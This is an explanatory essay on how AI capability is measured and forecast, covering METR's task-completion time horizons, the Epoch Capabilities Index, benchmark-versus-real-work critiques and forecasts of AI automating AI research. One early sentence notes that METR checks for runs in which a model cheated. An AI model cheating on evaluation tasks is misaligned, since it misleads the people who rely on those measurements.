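METR measures how hard a task is for a model by how long it takes people. The version of the test it used until autumn 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scored each result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task, but that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

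The model then attempts every task six times. METR checks for runs in which it cheated, and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

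t = 2^(α/β)

Suppose α is 4.9 and β is 0.7. The 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. For 80% reliability, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon drops to

2^((4.9 − 1.39) / 0.7) ≈ 32 minutes

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

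Time horizons are measured in the time a person needs for a task, so the model's own speed doesn't affect the score. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, largely because they need fewer steps, but running the same model on faster chips would leave its horizon unchanged. The resources a model uses affect the score only through a limit on tokens and time per attempt, and METR checks whether the limit was generous enough. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

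The old tasks became too easy to measure the best models. When METR (2026) introduced the version with 228 tasks, it reported that only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of specialist work.

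Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, used new and harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which makes

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, because the human times for those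 tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for machines. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

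### One scale for many tests

Measuring a time horizon requires people to attempt the same tasks as the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by using only models' scores on existing tests. Most tests are informative for only a short time, because at first every model fails and soon every good model passes. Two models can also be hard to compare if they took different tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and each test a single difficulty, D:

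score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, depends on the test. A model whose capability, C, equals the test's difficulty, D, scores 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one for Elo ratings, with a test in place of the opponent. A computer adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that took different tests can be compared if enough other models' scores connect those tests.

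Only differences matter in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of an old language test. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts

GPT-4: 1 / (1 + e^(1.2)) ≈ 23%

GPT-5: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.95)) ≈ 88%

The public index puts the results on a different scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

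The index also predicts time horizons quite well. A straight line through the logarithm of the horizon accounts for 85% of the variance:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, close to its estimated horizon of 4 minutes. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, somewhat more than METR measured. So two methods with different assumptions rank models similarly, though both favour tasks that a computer can mark.

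The formula does not include speed or price. But the same model can have several entries, depending on how long it reasons, so test-time compute affects the score indirectly.

Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repairs and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They defend their simple formula on the grounds that it works, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on tests with more than 40 scores. Estimates of difficulty are less certain for the newest tests, because scores provide little information about a test's difficulty when nearly every model fails it. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to estimate the uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

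A harder problem is that nobody knows whether a one-point gain means the same amount everywhere on the index. In *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is linear growth. The formula for the horizon converts the same progress into a 7.6-fold increase every year, which is exponential growth. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. Either scale can show that one model is better than another, but neither can show by itself how much better.

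### Test scores and real work

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it is unsurprising that models have improved most on such work. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in test scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

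The writer Ramez Naam thinks the tests are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI with horizons estimated from the capability index. For the best model in September, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work, and 177 times the horizon of about 9 minutes from Google's.

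Part of this gap comes from converting one measure into another. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% reliability, and a model's horizon at 80% is much shorter, so 26.7 hours is probably too long even for METR's tasks. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could succeed on 80% of them. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of those he has data for.

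METR never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it compares a model with a new employee or a contractor rather than with someone who knows the project. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when the check is automatic, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. This is a good defence of the measurement, but not of using the 27 hours to predict when AI will replace a profession. Naam also reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the trend in horizons, like their level, is a poor guide to real work.

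### Speed as a tenth of general intelligence

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people and gave each a weight of 10%. Speed is one of the ten. The others are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision and hearing.

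The speed component covers simple tasks such as reading, writing, comparing symbols and reacting to a signal, much like psychologists' tests of processing speed. A system that excelled at all of these tasks and could do nothing else would score 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but each got 3 of the 10 points for speed, so all of the improvement came from other abilities.

The equal weights are hard to justify because they make reaction time and related abilities count as much as mathematics, which few employers would accept. An average can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, and a system with full marks everywhere else would score 90% but forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this themselves and publish all ten scores, which are more useful than the total.

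Pinker's objection to g applies here too, since the ten abilities come from studies of how people differ. The reply is that the definition concerns human-level intelligence, so a human list is the right place to start. The list can be used to check what a model lacks, but not to predict when it will gain those abilities or which jobs it could then do. The definition also sets no limit on running costs, so a system that needed a power station to match one adult would still qualify.

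### AI's share of AI research

Forecasters care particularly about whether AI can do AI research, because if it can, each model could help build a better one, and progress might speed up sharply. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

This measures real work rather than artificial tasks, which addresses Naam's main complaint about tests. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and it isn't obvious how to count research. If Claude makes small experiments so easy to run that the company runs ten times as many, Claude's share of the tasks goes up even if people still make every important decision.

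A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a bigger effect. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration:

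2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be less than 1.7. If both estimates are right, AI must also be making people faster at the work they still lead, or its share of the work must have grown since August.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The improvement itself is easier to see, because it shows in the capability index. But Lewis's objection fully applies here, because "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which has a clear meaning only if the points are equal in size.

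### Forecasts built on results

Moravec and Cotra had to guess how much computing human-level AI would need. Forecasters can instead extrapolate from the measured performance of existing models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability index to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

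Many of these forecasts still depend partly on computing. The AI Futures Project's earlier model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take before a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI. In the model, how soon AI reached that level depended on how fast computing grew and algorithms improved.

The group's latest forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group compares several methods:

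| What the method uses | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in models' research taste, meaning how well they choose what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
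| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters expect such a system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The dates agree more closely than the uncertainty seems to justify. Several of the methods use the same recent data, much of it from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group's own model gives another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the version with the fastest progress had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%, and the forecasters haven't been able to establish why the model was wrong.

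METR's estimate influenced the new forecast more than any other evidence, but its range is wide. At the lower end, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of that speedup, its contribution is 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure for May 2026 in one version of their forecast. If both figures were right, AI would have sped up research no more in November than it had six months earlier, and the forecasters would have no recent acceleration to extend into 2027.
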